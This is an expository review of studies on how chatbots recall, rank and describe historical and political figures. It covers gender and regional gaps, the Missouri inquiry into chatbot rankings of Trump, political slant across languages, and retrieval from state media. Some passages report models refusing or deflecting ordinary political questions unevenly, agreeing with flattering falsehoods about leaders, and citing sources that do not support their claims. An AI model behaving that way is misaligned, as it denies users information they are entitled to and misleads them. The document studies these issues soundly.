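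Early chatbots named very few women when asked for important historical people. Jun (2023) asked GPT-4 and Claude for the most important people in history, ten times in each of ten languages, and reported the results in a blog post (republished on another site in machine-garbled English as *The place Are All of the Girls?*). Women made up 5.4 per cent of GPT-4's names and 1.8 per cent of Claude's, and neither model named a woman when asked in Russian. Europeans made up 60 per cent of GPT-4's names and 52 per cent of Claude's. Jun told SC Media (2023) that even if history books have the same bias, chatbots perpetuate the myth that only men mattered.

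Her figures show a heavy imbalance, but there is no agreed list of important people to compare them with. Answers about prizewinners, however, can be checked against a known list. In *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who had won each Nobel Prize. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3.5 missed 24 per cent of the female laureates and 35 per cent of the male ones. GPT-4 missed 2 per cent of the women and 4 per cent of the men, and at higher temperatures its gap was no longer statistically significant.

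Women make up only about 5 per cent of laureates, but they had on average 260 per cent more Google results than the men. Oscar-winning actresses, by contrast, had 17 per cent fewer results than the actors, and GPT-3.5 missed more of them. The models seem to have recalled people better when there was more text about them, as in the studies of rare facts. However, one woman's fame does not necessarily improve recall of other women. Whenever GPT-4 wrongly gave a woman's name for a physics prize, the name was Marie Curie.

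In a larger study, *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the names of 100,000 physicists and checked whether the models could describe their work correctly. After the team adjusted for scientific impact and career stage, all three models still recognised men more often than women, while Wikipedia's coverage showed no significant gender gap. The models also recognised researchers in North America, Western Europe and Oceania more often than those in Asia, Africa and South America. The study measured what a model can say about a physicist when given the name, which is necessary for visibility but doesn't guarantee it.

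Liu and colleagues also examined 53 physicists whose Wikipedia pages appeared between the training cutoffs of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. They estimated that a new page raised a physicist's chance of being recognized by 27 percentage points, compared with similar physicists. Other coverage may explain some of the increase, since people often get a page after a prize or a burst of news. Still, the result suggests that adding a modest amount of text can help chatbots recognize a little-known scientist. The physicists came from a modern database of publications, so applying the result to long-dead scientists is an extrapolation.

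*Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models were asked to list the top 100 musicians, their lists concentrated on Western countries, especially the United States, and largely left out Asia and Africa. Lists of composers leaned more towards Europe but included a surprising number of Americans. Changing the language of the request had no clear effect, although it did in the invention audit.

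Whether models choose a region more or less often than people do can depend on the question. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people asked to name ten Olympic swimmers chose Asian swimmers 28 per cent of the time, more than any of six models did. But when asked to write about a successful country, the models chose Asian countries 57 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for people.

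*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) compared authors whose papers three models recommended with the real distribution of authors, and found no significant difference in gender or country. But the real distribution is mostly male. A chatbot that matched the historical record in this way would rarely name a woman in a list of Renaissance painters, and its developer has to decide whether to treat that as accuracy or as a fault.

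Tests of current models mostly concern stereotypes and first names, so it is unclear how far the gap Jun found has narrowed. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested how ten models attributed stereotyped phrases to men and women. Two models were more likely to attribute masculine phrases to women than feminine phrases to men, three showed the reverse, and five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference. Because current models show no common direction of bias, a 2023 result from GPT-4 is a poor guide to what any of them would do now.

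### How a small lean becomes a fixed ranking

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to name the greater general, Hannibal or Scipio, in one word. The model gives Hannibal a probability of 0.55 and Scipio 0.45. If the software always picks the likelier word, the answer is Hannibal every time. With a weighted draw at temperature T,

Hannibal's share = 0.55^(1/T) ÷ (0.55^(1/T) + 0.45^(1/T))

That gives 55 per cent at a temperature of 1, about 57 per cent at 0.7 and 73 per cent at 0.2. In practice, Rhue and colleagues found that their models repeated the same names from run to run at a temperature of zero and varied them at higher temperatures.

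A longer ranking can exaggerate a lean much more. If a model ranks five rulers one place at a time, its most likely choice might have a probability of 0.25 for first place, then 0.30, 0.38 and 0.55 as fewer names remain. Software that always takes the most likely choice would print the same order every time. Weighted draws at T = 1 would produce that order with a probability of 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.38 × 0.55, or less than 2 per cent of the time. A user who sees the ranking once cannot tell whether the model strongly favours that order or rates others almost as likely.

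Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly shows how far its answers lean toward one figure, but detecting a small lean takes many answers. At a temperature of 1, a researcher needs at least about 400 answers to distinguish a 55–45 split from an even one. With 20 answers, the margin of error is about 22 points either way.

The order in which a question names two figures can hide or reverse a model's preference between them. Guey and colleagues note that models used as judges tend to favour the first option they read. If a model had an underlying 55 per cent preference for Hannibal over Scipio, and being named first added ten points, it would choose Hannibal 65 per cent of the time when asked "Hannibal or Scipio?" but only 45 per cent when asked "Scipio or Hannibal?" Two researchers who used different orders would report opposite favourites. Averaging the two results recovers the 55 per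 cent, which is why Guey and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders.

Forcing models to choose also affects the result. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, made six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 answers, the models favoured names that were older, more popular, white and less stereotypically male, but this preference depended heavily on the sentence. Jun found almost the reverse for gender in lists of great people, so neither result shows how a model treats gender in general.

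Ranking, unlike rating, does not allow ties. A model that would give four rulers seven out of ten each must still put one last if asked to rank them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical decisions, in which applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable effect of the name, yet switching between rating and ranking changed the results about as much as the demographic differences did. The experiment did not involve historical figures, but people auditing how a model judges rulers could easily mistake an effect of the question format for a bias in the model.

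### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In July 2025, a single ranking led to a government inquiry. On 23 June, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, asked six chatbots to rank the last five US presidents "from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism." The five were Bill Clinton, George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Donald Trump (Washington Examiner, 2025). All are recent leaders, but the same problem arises with any ranking of historical rulers.

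| Chatbot | Trump's place | Reasons MRC reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Last | Remarks after the 2017 Charlottesville rally |
| ChatGPT | Last | Weak response to far-right antisemitic violence |
| Meta AI | Last | "Overreach", including a threat to Harvard's tax status |
| Copilot | None | Declined to rank |
| Grok | First | Moving the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords |
| DeepSeek | First | The same, and an order protecting Jewish students |

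The chatbots reached opposite verdicts from some of the same evidence. Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek all cited Trump's remark about "very fine people on both sides" at Charlottesville. Gemini counted it against him. Grok added that he later condemned neo-Nazis, which MRC considers essential context. DeepSeek praised his response to the rally despite the controversy.

All three chatbots that put Trump last could search the web, whereas MRC did not use DeepSeek's search function. Some of the difference in rankings may therefore come from the pages that search engines ranked highest rather than from the models. MRC published only one ranking for each chatbot, so its results don't show whether a chatbot would give the same ranking again. When JTA repeated the question on ChatGPT for *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, the chatbot's reasons included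 Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes and his use of the slur "shylock".

On 9 July Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. His office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, called the ranking request a "straightforward historical question". In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) argued that the company might be breaching the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act by misleading consumers about its product. He asked whether Microsoft had a policy of disfavouring people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe that its algorithms did so. He also asked for all documents about suppressing particular inputs and records of why the chatbot had ranked Trump unfavourably.

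But Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, had not ranked Trump. Bailey's letter listed it among the three chatbots that ranked him last, although MRC, the source the letter cited, reported that Copilot had refused. The press release accused all four companies of misleading answers but named only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as having ranked Trump last.

Bailey asked for voluntary compliance and told Microsoft to contact his office if it needed more than 30 days. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* noted that he had sent no letter to xAI, the maker of Grok. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or did not respond. The free-speech organisation FIRE reports in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* that no lawsuit followed and that Bailey has since left office. FIRE argues that the ranking is protected political speech.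 Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an official cannot use the threat of a consumer investigation to change how a company's product ranks the president.

There is no neutral way to rank presidents on a criterion whose meaning is disputed. Bailey judged them mainly by their support for Israel, while the reasons ChatGPT gave JTA concerned Trump's words and associations. MRC used a third measure, the number of antisemitic incidents, which rose from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024, mostly while Biden was president.

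Suppose one president scores 9 out of 10 for policy towards Israel and 3 for his public remarks, and another scores 6 and 7. If policy has a weight of w and remarks have a weight of 1 − w, the first president comes out ahead when

9w + 3(1 − w) > 6w + 7(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Two people who agree on every score can still disagree about who comes first, and no historical fact settles the weights.

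A chatbot that declines to rank figures avoids that choice but gives the user less information. In July 2025 the same MRC researchers asked seven chatbots to say in one word whether various leaders were good. According to NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* (2025), Claude, Copilot and Gemini mostly replied with words such as "subjective" or "complex", and DeepSeek refused to answer about Xi Jinping or Mao Zedong. "Complex" is a fair one-word reply about many rulers, but a chatbot that uses it for some and gives a direct verdict on others is treating them differently.

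Parts of a contested ranking can still be right or wrong. Meta AI ranked Biden first even though, according to its own answer, its search results had no direct information on his stance on antisemitism. That is a fault under any criterion. MRC could have asked for separate rankings on policy towards Israel, public remarks and recorded incidents, repeating each request several times with the presidents listed in different orders. The answers would have shown whether the chatbots differed on the facts or only on how much weight they gave each kind of fact.

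## How chatbots judge the same figure across models and languages

Most people who ask a chatbot about a ruler want a description, but the facts and adjectives in that description can still imply a verdict. Buyl and colleagues measured these verdicts for 3,991 political figures across 19 language models and the six official UN languages. Their study has since appeared in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence.

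### Describing a person, then rating the description

The team took its names from Pantheon, a database of notable people drawn from Wikipedia. They kept people who were born after 1850, lived past 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. Just over half were politicians or soldiers, and the rest included activists, writers and the footballer Romelu Lukaku. These rules exclude Popov, who died too early, and Leopold II, who was born too early, so the results concern relatively recent figures.

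In each test, the researchers first gave a model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then opened a new conversation, showed the same model its own description as something "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model chose from five options between "very negative" and "very positive", which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral.

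The indirect route helped with two problems. Earlier researchers had found that models' answers to political questionnaires change with the wording. In trial runs, models also often refused to discuss a person's morality, but they refused much less when the task was presented as judging a stranger's text.

GPT-4o checked every description against the person's Wikipedia summary. The team discarded 14 per cent because the model had either refused to answer or described somebody else. For example, the Chinese model Baichuan described Dmitry Pavlov as a physiologist known for his work with dogs. After further checks, 257,417 of the 307,307 answers remained.

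Each model graded its own text, so a high score could reflect a favorable description or a lenient grader. Scores were higher in Arabic and Chinese than in the other languages, and lowest in Russian. Buyl and colleagues could not tell why, so they looked mainly at which figures a model rated higher or lower than expected from its own average. They could have separated the two explanations by translating all the descriptions into one language and giving them to the same judges, as Waight and colleagues did with GPT-3.5's answers.

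### Differences by language and by developer

To find patterns among thousands of people, the team had GPT-4 label each person with tags from a list of 61, such as support for human rights or hostility to the United States. In English, French and Spanish, the models rated people associated with human rights, equality, minorities and the environment relatively favourably. In Chinese, they rated supporters of the People's Republic more favourably than its critics. Russian answers favoured figures friendly to Russia or the Soviet Union and critical of the West, while Arabic answers favoured advocates of free markets.

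When the team grouped the models by the developer's region, the divisions were broadly similar, with the two models from Arab countries furthest from the rest. But these regional averages also reflect language, because the team questioned each model only in languages it supports. The Arab models answered in Arabic and English and the three Russian models in Russian and English, whereas GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered in all six languages.

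The team then compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with US models answering in English. The people whom the US models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those whom the Chinese models rated much more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. With four Chinese and six US models, each person's gap is based on ten scores at most, so some of the largest gaps among almost 4,000 people are probably due to chance, but chance would not produce such a consistent pattern.

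Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, and Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's model favoured figures linked to sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's favoured those linked to economic planning. The researchers suggest that Baidu was serving the home market and Alibaba an international one. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so these differences may have changed.

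Buyl and colleagues decline to call any model neutral because they think where neutrality lies is itself a political question. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants viewpoints to compete openly rather than give way to a supposedly neutral one. On this view, variety among chatbots is healthy and a monopoly would be dangerous. They also warn that governments could abuse a law requiring neutrality. Interviewed by Dolan (2026) for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, co-author Tijl De Bie said that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". He compared chatbots to newspapers, which democracies protect without requiring them to be value-free.

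This argument is persuasive for verdicts but weaker for omissions, because a description of Stalin that left out the purges might get a higher score in this audit.

### Democratic and authoritarian leaders

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked about leaders directly. They adapted 39 questions from opinion surveys, such as whether a leader "can get things done", and put them to eight models in English and Mandarin. The questions covered the current leaders of 197 states, which the team classed as democratic or authoritarian using a standard political science dataset. Each answer was a number x from 1 to 4, which they rescaled:

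favourability = (x − 2.5) ÷ 1.5

A score of −1 is wholly unfavourable and +1 wholly favourable. The table gives the averages.

| Model | English, authoritarian | English, democratic | Mandarin, authoritarian | Mandarin, democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
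| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

All eight models preferred democratic leaders in both languages. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that this preference weakens in Mandarin, which is true of six models, but it grew slightly in Gemini and Grok. Claude and Grok refused many questions, so their scores are less reliable.

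Scores for authoritarian leaders rose by 0.17 on average when the language changed from English to Mandarin, while scores for democratic leaders rose by 0.10. More than half of the rise for authoritarian leaders could therefore come from a general tendency to give warmer answers in Mandarin, which would fit the high Chinese scores that Buyl and colleagues found. The remaining 0.06 is about a tenth of a point on the original four-point scale.

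The team also asked every model "Who is a {nationality} role model?" for 222 nationalities. The question doesn't mention politics, but political figures made up 38 per cent of the names in English and 45 per cent in Mandarin. They included dead leaders as well as living ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, classed 36 per cent of the political figures named in English as authoritarian, and 42 per cent of those named in Mandarin. These authoritarian figures were about one in seven of all the names in English and one in five in Mandarin. GPT-4o named Islam Karimov, who ruled Uzbekistan until his death in 2016, Claude named Fidel Castro, and Gemini named Bashar al-Assad.

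The models may have taken "role model" to mean a famous person. When the researchers added a definition that stressed doing good for others, three of the models named fewer authoritarian figures but still named some. For countries under authoritarian rule, 67 per cent of the politicians named were authoritarian, but a country that has had only autocrats since independence has few democratic leaders to choose from. The models could still have named a writer or a doctor. The researchers did not ask people the same question, so the study does not show whether chatbots name more autocrats than people would.

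### Flattering falsehoods

A chatbot's favourable view of a leader would matter more if it made the chatbot accept false claims about him. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, tested this with six living leaders: Emmanuel Macron, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. In March 2025 they first asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral to rate the leaders from 1 to 5 in several policy areas.

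The models did not simply favour their own countries' leaders. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the Western models did, especially in simplified Chinese, but it consistently rated Macron above him. Mistral, a French model, rated Macron no higher than the other models did.

The researchers then told GPT-4o and DeepSeek to hold a given opinion of a leader, from very unfavourable to very favourable, and asked how far they agreed with false or misleading statements about him. The flattering statements included claims that Putin rides bears and that he knelt before Xi in Moscow, and the hostile ones included a rumour that Xi was under house arrest during a coup. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more both models agreed with the flattering statements. The assigned opinion had a weaker and less regular effect on agreement with hostile statements. GPT-4o's agreement with them changed little,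 and DeepSeek rejected those about Xi and Macron whatever opinion it was assigned.

Chang and colleagues infer that safeguards against abusive content block attacks on leaders but not flattery, which would make chatbots better suited to glorifying a leader than to smearing his rivals. This is plausible, but they tested only one statement of each kind per leader. The hostile claim about Macron concerned his wife's gender, and a model might reject it for reasons unrelated to him.

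Like the slanted requests in the HistoricalMisinfo tests, this experiment measures how a model follows an instruction. It doesn't show that DeepSeek, which rated Xi higher, is more likely to accept flattering stories about him in ordinary use. The result is more relevant to system prompts, since a developer who told a chatbot to admire a national founder might also make it more likely to repeat legends about him.

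Chang and colleagues also tried to distinguish bias in the training text from safeguards added by the developer. They thought DeepSeek's slightly negative rating of Xi on human rights probably came from Western reporting in its training text. They read DeepSeek's working notes for signs of safeguards. When asked to rate Xi, the model wrote that the topic was "highly sensitive" and that it should avoid commenting on domestic policies, but its final answer expressed firm support for his leadership.

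The notes are a useful clue because they mention a restriction that the answer omits, but they are generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. A system prompt, post-training examples, or cautiously worded Chinese documents in the pretraining text could each have led DeepSeek to write such a note. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether such notes are true reasoning.

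### What specialists found on historical memory

All these scores came from models, but Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) used human experts in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*. They tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025 on 30 topics from 15 countries, in English and local languages. One group of specialists wrote a reference paragraph on each topic, and a second group scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

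Answers on historical memory and corruption averaged 3.98, compared with 4.13 for social policy. The difference is small, and the study does not give a separate average for historical memory. On Argentina, the experts found that most chatbots correctly outlined the dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, its state terror and the later truth commission. The chatbots varied in how carefully they treated the disputed number of victims, the changing policy on amnesties and trials, and how present-day politicians use the period. Some answers read like a museum text with a "never again" message, and others were so general that they blurred the distinctions between victims, perpetrators and bystanders.

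Peru had the lowest score for balance of any country, 3.38. The chatbots covered its truth commission's findings on the internal armed conflict more fully than the continuing arguments over how Peruvians teach, commemorate or deny that history. Across several countries, the experts found that the chatbots used vague phrases such as "tensions" and "complex legacies" instead of naming those involved. This resembles softening, the most common failure in the HistoricalMisinfo tests.

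The experts gave their highest overall scores to Grok and Gemini, the two models that Buyl and colleagues had found at opposite ends of the range among US models. The two studies tested different versions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that two chatbots can lean in different directions and both satisfy specialists. The experts scored answers about events and institutions, and a different panel might have scored them differently. An expert reviewing a biography of the Argentine dictator Jorge Videla would also have to judge how much personal responsibility it assigned him.

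### From a difference to its cause

Audits like these show that answers differ, but several possible causes usually change together. Suppose Chinese models gave Mao an average score of 0.80 in Chinese and 0.65 in English, while US models gave him 0.60 in Chinese and 0.45 in English. Comparing Chinese models in Chinese with US models in English would show a gap of 0.35. The other two scores show that 0.15 of this gap is associated with the language and 0.20 with the developer. Buyl and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could do this calculation for the figures they covered.

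The effect of the developer combines several causes, including the choice of training documents, the system prompt and the law. The effect of language could come from pretraining text or from post-training in that language. Buyl and colleagues argue that regional differences reflect design choices as well as the text available in each language, but they count the selection of training text among those choices. They did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little information.

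Refusals raise the same problem. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five Western models 145 sensitive political questions. According to CEIAS, a research institute, the Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of the questions and the Western ones no more than 3 per cent. Censorship rules may explain the gap, since Chinese services have to register with the state internet regulator before they launch, but *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026) notes that the models also had different training data.

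Chatbots can treat leaders differently even within one language. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial models in English for pamphlets criticising world leaders and governments. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern* reports that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse if the leader or government restricted speech. Claude declined to criticise China's leader, Thailand's king or Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Fortune (2026) reports that the board could not determine the cause, but suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies might have weighed legal and commercial risks.

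Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it can help show whether a bias comes from the pre-training data or from later training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) made this comparison for seven small models from the United States, France and China. They gave the models descriptions of conflicts between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and measured which country each model rated as more justified. They swapped the countries' roles and order to cancel out any preference for a particular role or position. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, with a score equivalent to choosing it about 46 per cent of the time. After post-training, the equivalent figure was 95 per cent.

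In six of the seven model families, post-training moved answers about China in the direction one would expect from the developer's country. But chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, but concede that base models may have preferences that a forced choice between two countries doesn't reveal.

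That possibility could reconcile their result with Waight and colleagues' experiment, in which adding scripted news to a model's pretraining made it more favourable to China's government. The added text may create associations that appear only after post-training teaches the model to give opinions. Nobody has tested this for historical figures, though the biography-completion test suggested for talkie and its modern twin could also be used to compare a base model with its assistant.

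### Whether the slant moves readers

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether slanted history affects the people who read it. They recruited 1,912 people who roughly matched the US population and randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of text:

- Wikipedia's summaries
- GPT-4o's summaries, written on the instruction to act as a historian and teacher
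- GPT-4o's summaries with a deliberately liberal framing
- GPT-4o's summaries with a deliberately conservative framing

All participants read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The AI summaries were factually accurate. After each text, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The team scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

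| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.14 is small. If opinions followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the texts had no effect. For the liberal framing, that share would be about 58 per cent.

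All three differences were statistically significant, but the evidence is weakest for the default summaries. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. The liberal framing had a similar effect on all three groups, while the conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives.

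Wikipedia has its own slant, so the default result shows only that GPT-4o's version moved readers in a more liberal direction than Wikipedia's did. The result may also reflect differences in style. Comparing the liberal and conservative summaries avoids this problem because GPT-4o wrote both. Their readers differed by 0.31 points, which is the study's clearest evidence that framing alone can change opinions.

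The experiment used one model, now out of date, and two US events. In further tests, GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events in a liberal way, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian, but the team did not measure how readers responded to those summaries. Readers in the experiment gave their opinions right after reading, so the effect may fade within days, or it may build up in a pupil who uses a chatbot for every history assignment. None of the texts was a biography, and a reader who already admires or detests a famous ruler may be harder to influence than one who has never heard of the Seattle strike.

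## Retrieval as a source of error and as a remedy

A chatbot that searches before it answers draws on both the pages it finds and what its model learned in training. A search can supply the birth date of a bishop about whom the model learned little, but it can also return a government's flattering account of its founder. The answer can change within days if the search results do.

### From a question to a cited answer

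Software first turns the user's words into a search query. A user who has been discussing radio may ask, "When was Popov born?" The query has to become something like "Alexander Popov physicist date of birth", because an Olympic swimmer has the same name. Without the word "physicist", the chatbot may give the swimmer's birthday and link to a reliable page about him. Adak, Meher and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *REVERSUM* when they searched the Internet Archive, a digital library, for books about people with thin Wikipedia biographies. Their program took the first readable item for each name, but shared names produced so many irrelevant results that a postgraduate student had to check the links by hand.

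The search then compares the query with the available documents. Many systems do this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and pick the passages whose numbers are most similar to the query's. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which such systems favoured documents in the language of the question, or in languages with a lot of text online. A question in Russian about who invented radio would then tend to bring up Russian pages, which usually credit Popov, and this could widen the language gap that Guey and colleagues found.

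NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported an example from current affairs. When asked in Mandarin about a petition against Taiwan's president, DeepSeek repeated a false figure from the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

Next, the system ranks what it has found. One publisher can crowd out the rest by producing enough pages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence chatbots more than human readers. Adak and colleagues used a ranking method that limits repetition. After choosing the most relevant passage, it scores each remaining one as

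score = λ × relevance to the query − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest passage already chosen

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the system has already chosen a page that credits Marconi. A near-copy with a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.95 scores −0.035. A page about Popov with a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.10, so it comes next. But the method only compares texts. Ten outlets that each rewrite the same official biography in their own words could still take up most of the places.

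The system then passes the top few results to the model, sometimes as short extracts. Adak and colleagues cut books into passages of 600 to 1,200 characters and passed two to five of them to the model. Five passages of 1,000 characters hold about 800 words, less than 1 per cent of a 100,000-word biography. If the query is "life of Leopold II", passages about his childhood and his buildings may match it better than a chapter on forced labour that rarely mentions his name. The answer would then leave out the Congo even though the book covers it in detail. Current chatbots can read much longer extracts, which reduces this risk but doesn't help if the right book ranks too low in the search results.

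Finally, the model writes an answer and attaches citations. If it misreads a source, it can cite that source for a claim the source rejects. Linda Hall Library's article on Popov, for example, mentions the common belief that Marconi invented radio in order to dispute it. A chatbot that took only the belief from the article would wrongly cite it as support for crediting Marconi.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested how often cited pages support the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. They ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026, collected 7,583 summaries and split them into about 98,000 claims. They then used a model to compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. For 7.0 per cent of the claims, the text they could collect from the cited pages did not mention the point. For another 2.7 per cent, a cited page contradicted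 the claim, and for 1.4 per cent, the cited pages disagreed with one another. Only 42 per cent of the summaries had support for every claim.

Half of these searches were about sport, so the rates for biographies may differ. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the sources was only weakly related to how faithfully the summaries reported them. Better sources alone would therefore not stop a chatbot from misreporting a good biography.

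### State media on the open web

The pages a chatbot can search matter as much as how it searches them. Li and colleagues built WorldStateMedia, a collection of 118 million articles from the state media of 136 countries in 114 languages. They found the articles by searching FineWeb, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl that developers use for pretraining, for the web addresses of known state outlets. "State media" here includes both editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT.

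In the English part of the collection, controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. Most of the rise came in late 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and from 2024, when the number from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level. Li and colleagues attribute that fall to publishers blocking web crawlers.

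The 93 per cent is a share of a small and shrinking category. The last two rows of the table show the share of state media in all English pages multiplied by the share from each kind of outlet.

| Share of English web pages in the crawl (%) | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Independent outlets | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Controlled outlets therefore grew only slightly as a share of all English pages, while independent public broadcasters almost disappeared. The team applied each outlet's 2025 label to every year, including to the US government's foreign broadcasters, which moved from independent to controlled that year. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent.

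State media supply only 0.2 per cent of web pages in Chinese but far more in some smaller languages. Their share is 17.8 per cent in Uyghur, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian, mostly from controlled outlets. The 7.7 per cent share in Norwegian Nynorsk comes entirely from independent broadcasters, so a high share doesn't always mean government control. These figures probably understate official influence, because searching by web address misses reposts on other sites, which Waight and colleagues found all over the Chinese web.

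A search engine's index can include pages that are missing from a training crawl, because a publisher may block the crawlers that collect training text and still appear in Google. At the time of Xu and colleagues' study, publishers could keep their pages out of Google's AI summaries only through settings that also affected their ordinary search listings, which gave them a reason not to opt out. The pages a chatbot can search may therefore include more independent journalism than the crawl does.

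The articles describe the same people differently depending on whether the outlet is Russian or Ukrainian. Refat Chubarov leads the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. Russian state outlets report that Russia banned him for extremist statements, while Ukrainian ones present him as the head of the Mejlis and a member of parliament. Russian outlets give Sergey Aksyonov, Crimea's Russian-backed leader, his official title, while Ukrainian ones call his administration a "puppet government".

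The Russian side is also much larger in English. The comparison drew on about 216,000 English articles from Russian state outlets and 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. A search limited to English-language state media would usually return the Russian version first simply because there is more of it.

### Changing the sources in territorial disputes

Li and colleagues next tested whether such articles change a model's answers. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, posing each dispute in English and in the claimants' languages. The model had to choose which country a territory belongs to. It answered without documents, with Wikipedia articles, with the claimants' English-language state media, or with their state media in their own languages. In one version of the test, the documents for a question in Russian came only from Russian outlets. In another, the documents for every question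 came from the pooled outlets of all the claimants.

The study treats Wikipedia's answer as correct and measures the difference between languages as

gap = (C − N) ÷ N

C is the share of answers that match Wikipedia when the question is in the language of the country that controls the territory, and N is the average share for the other claimants' languages. If C is 80 per cent and N is 40 per cent, the gap is (80 − 40)/40, or 100 per cent.

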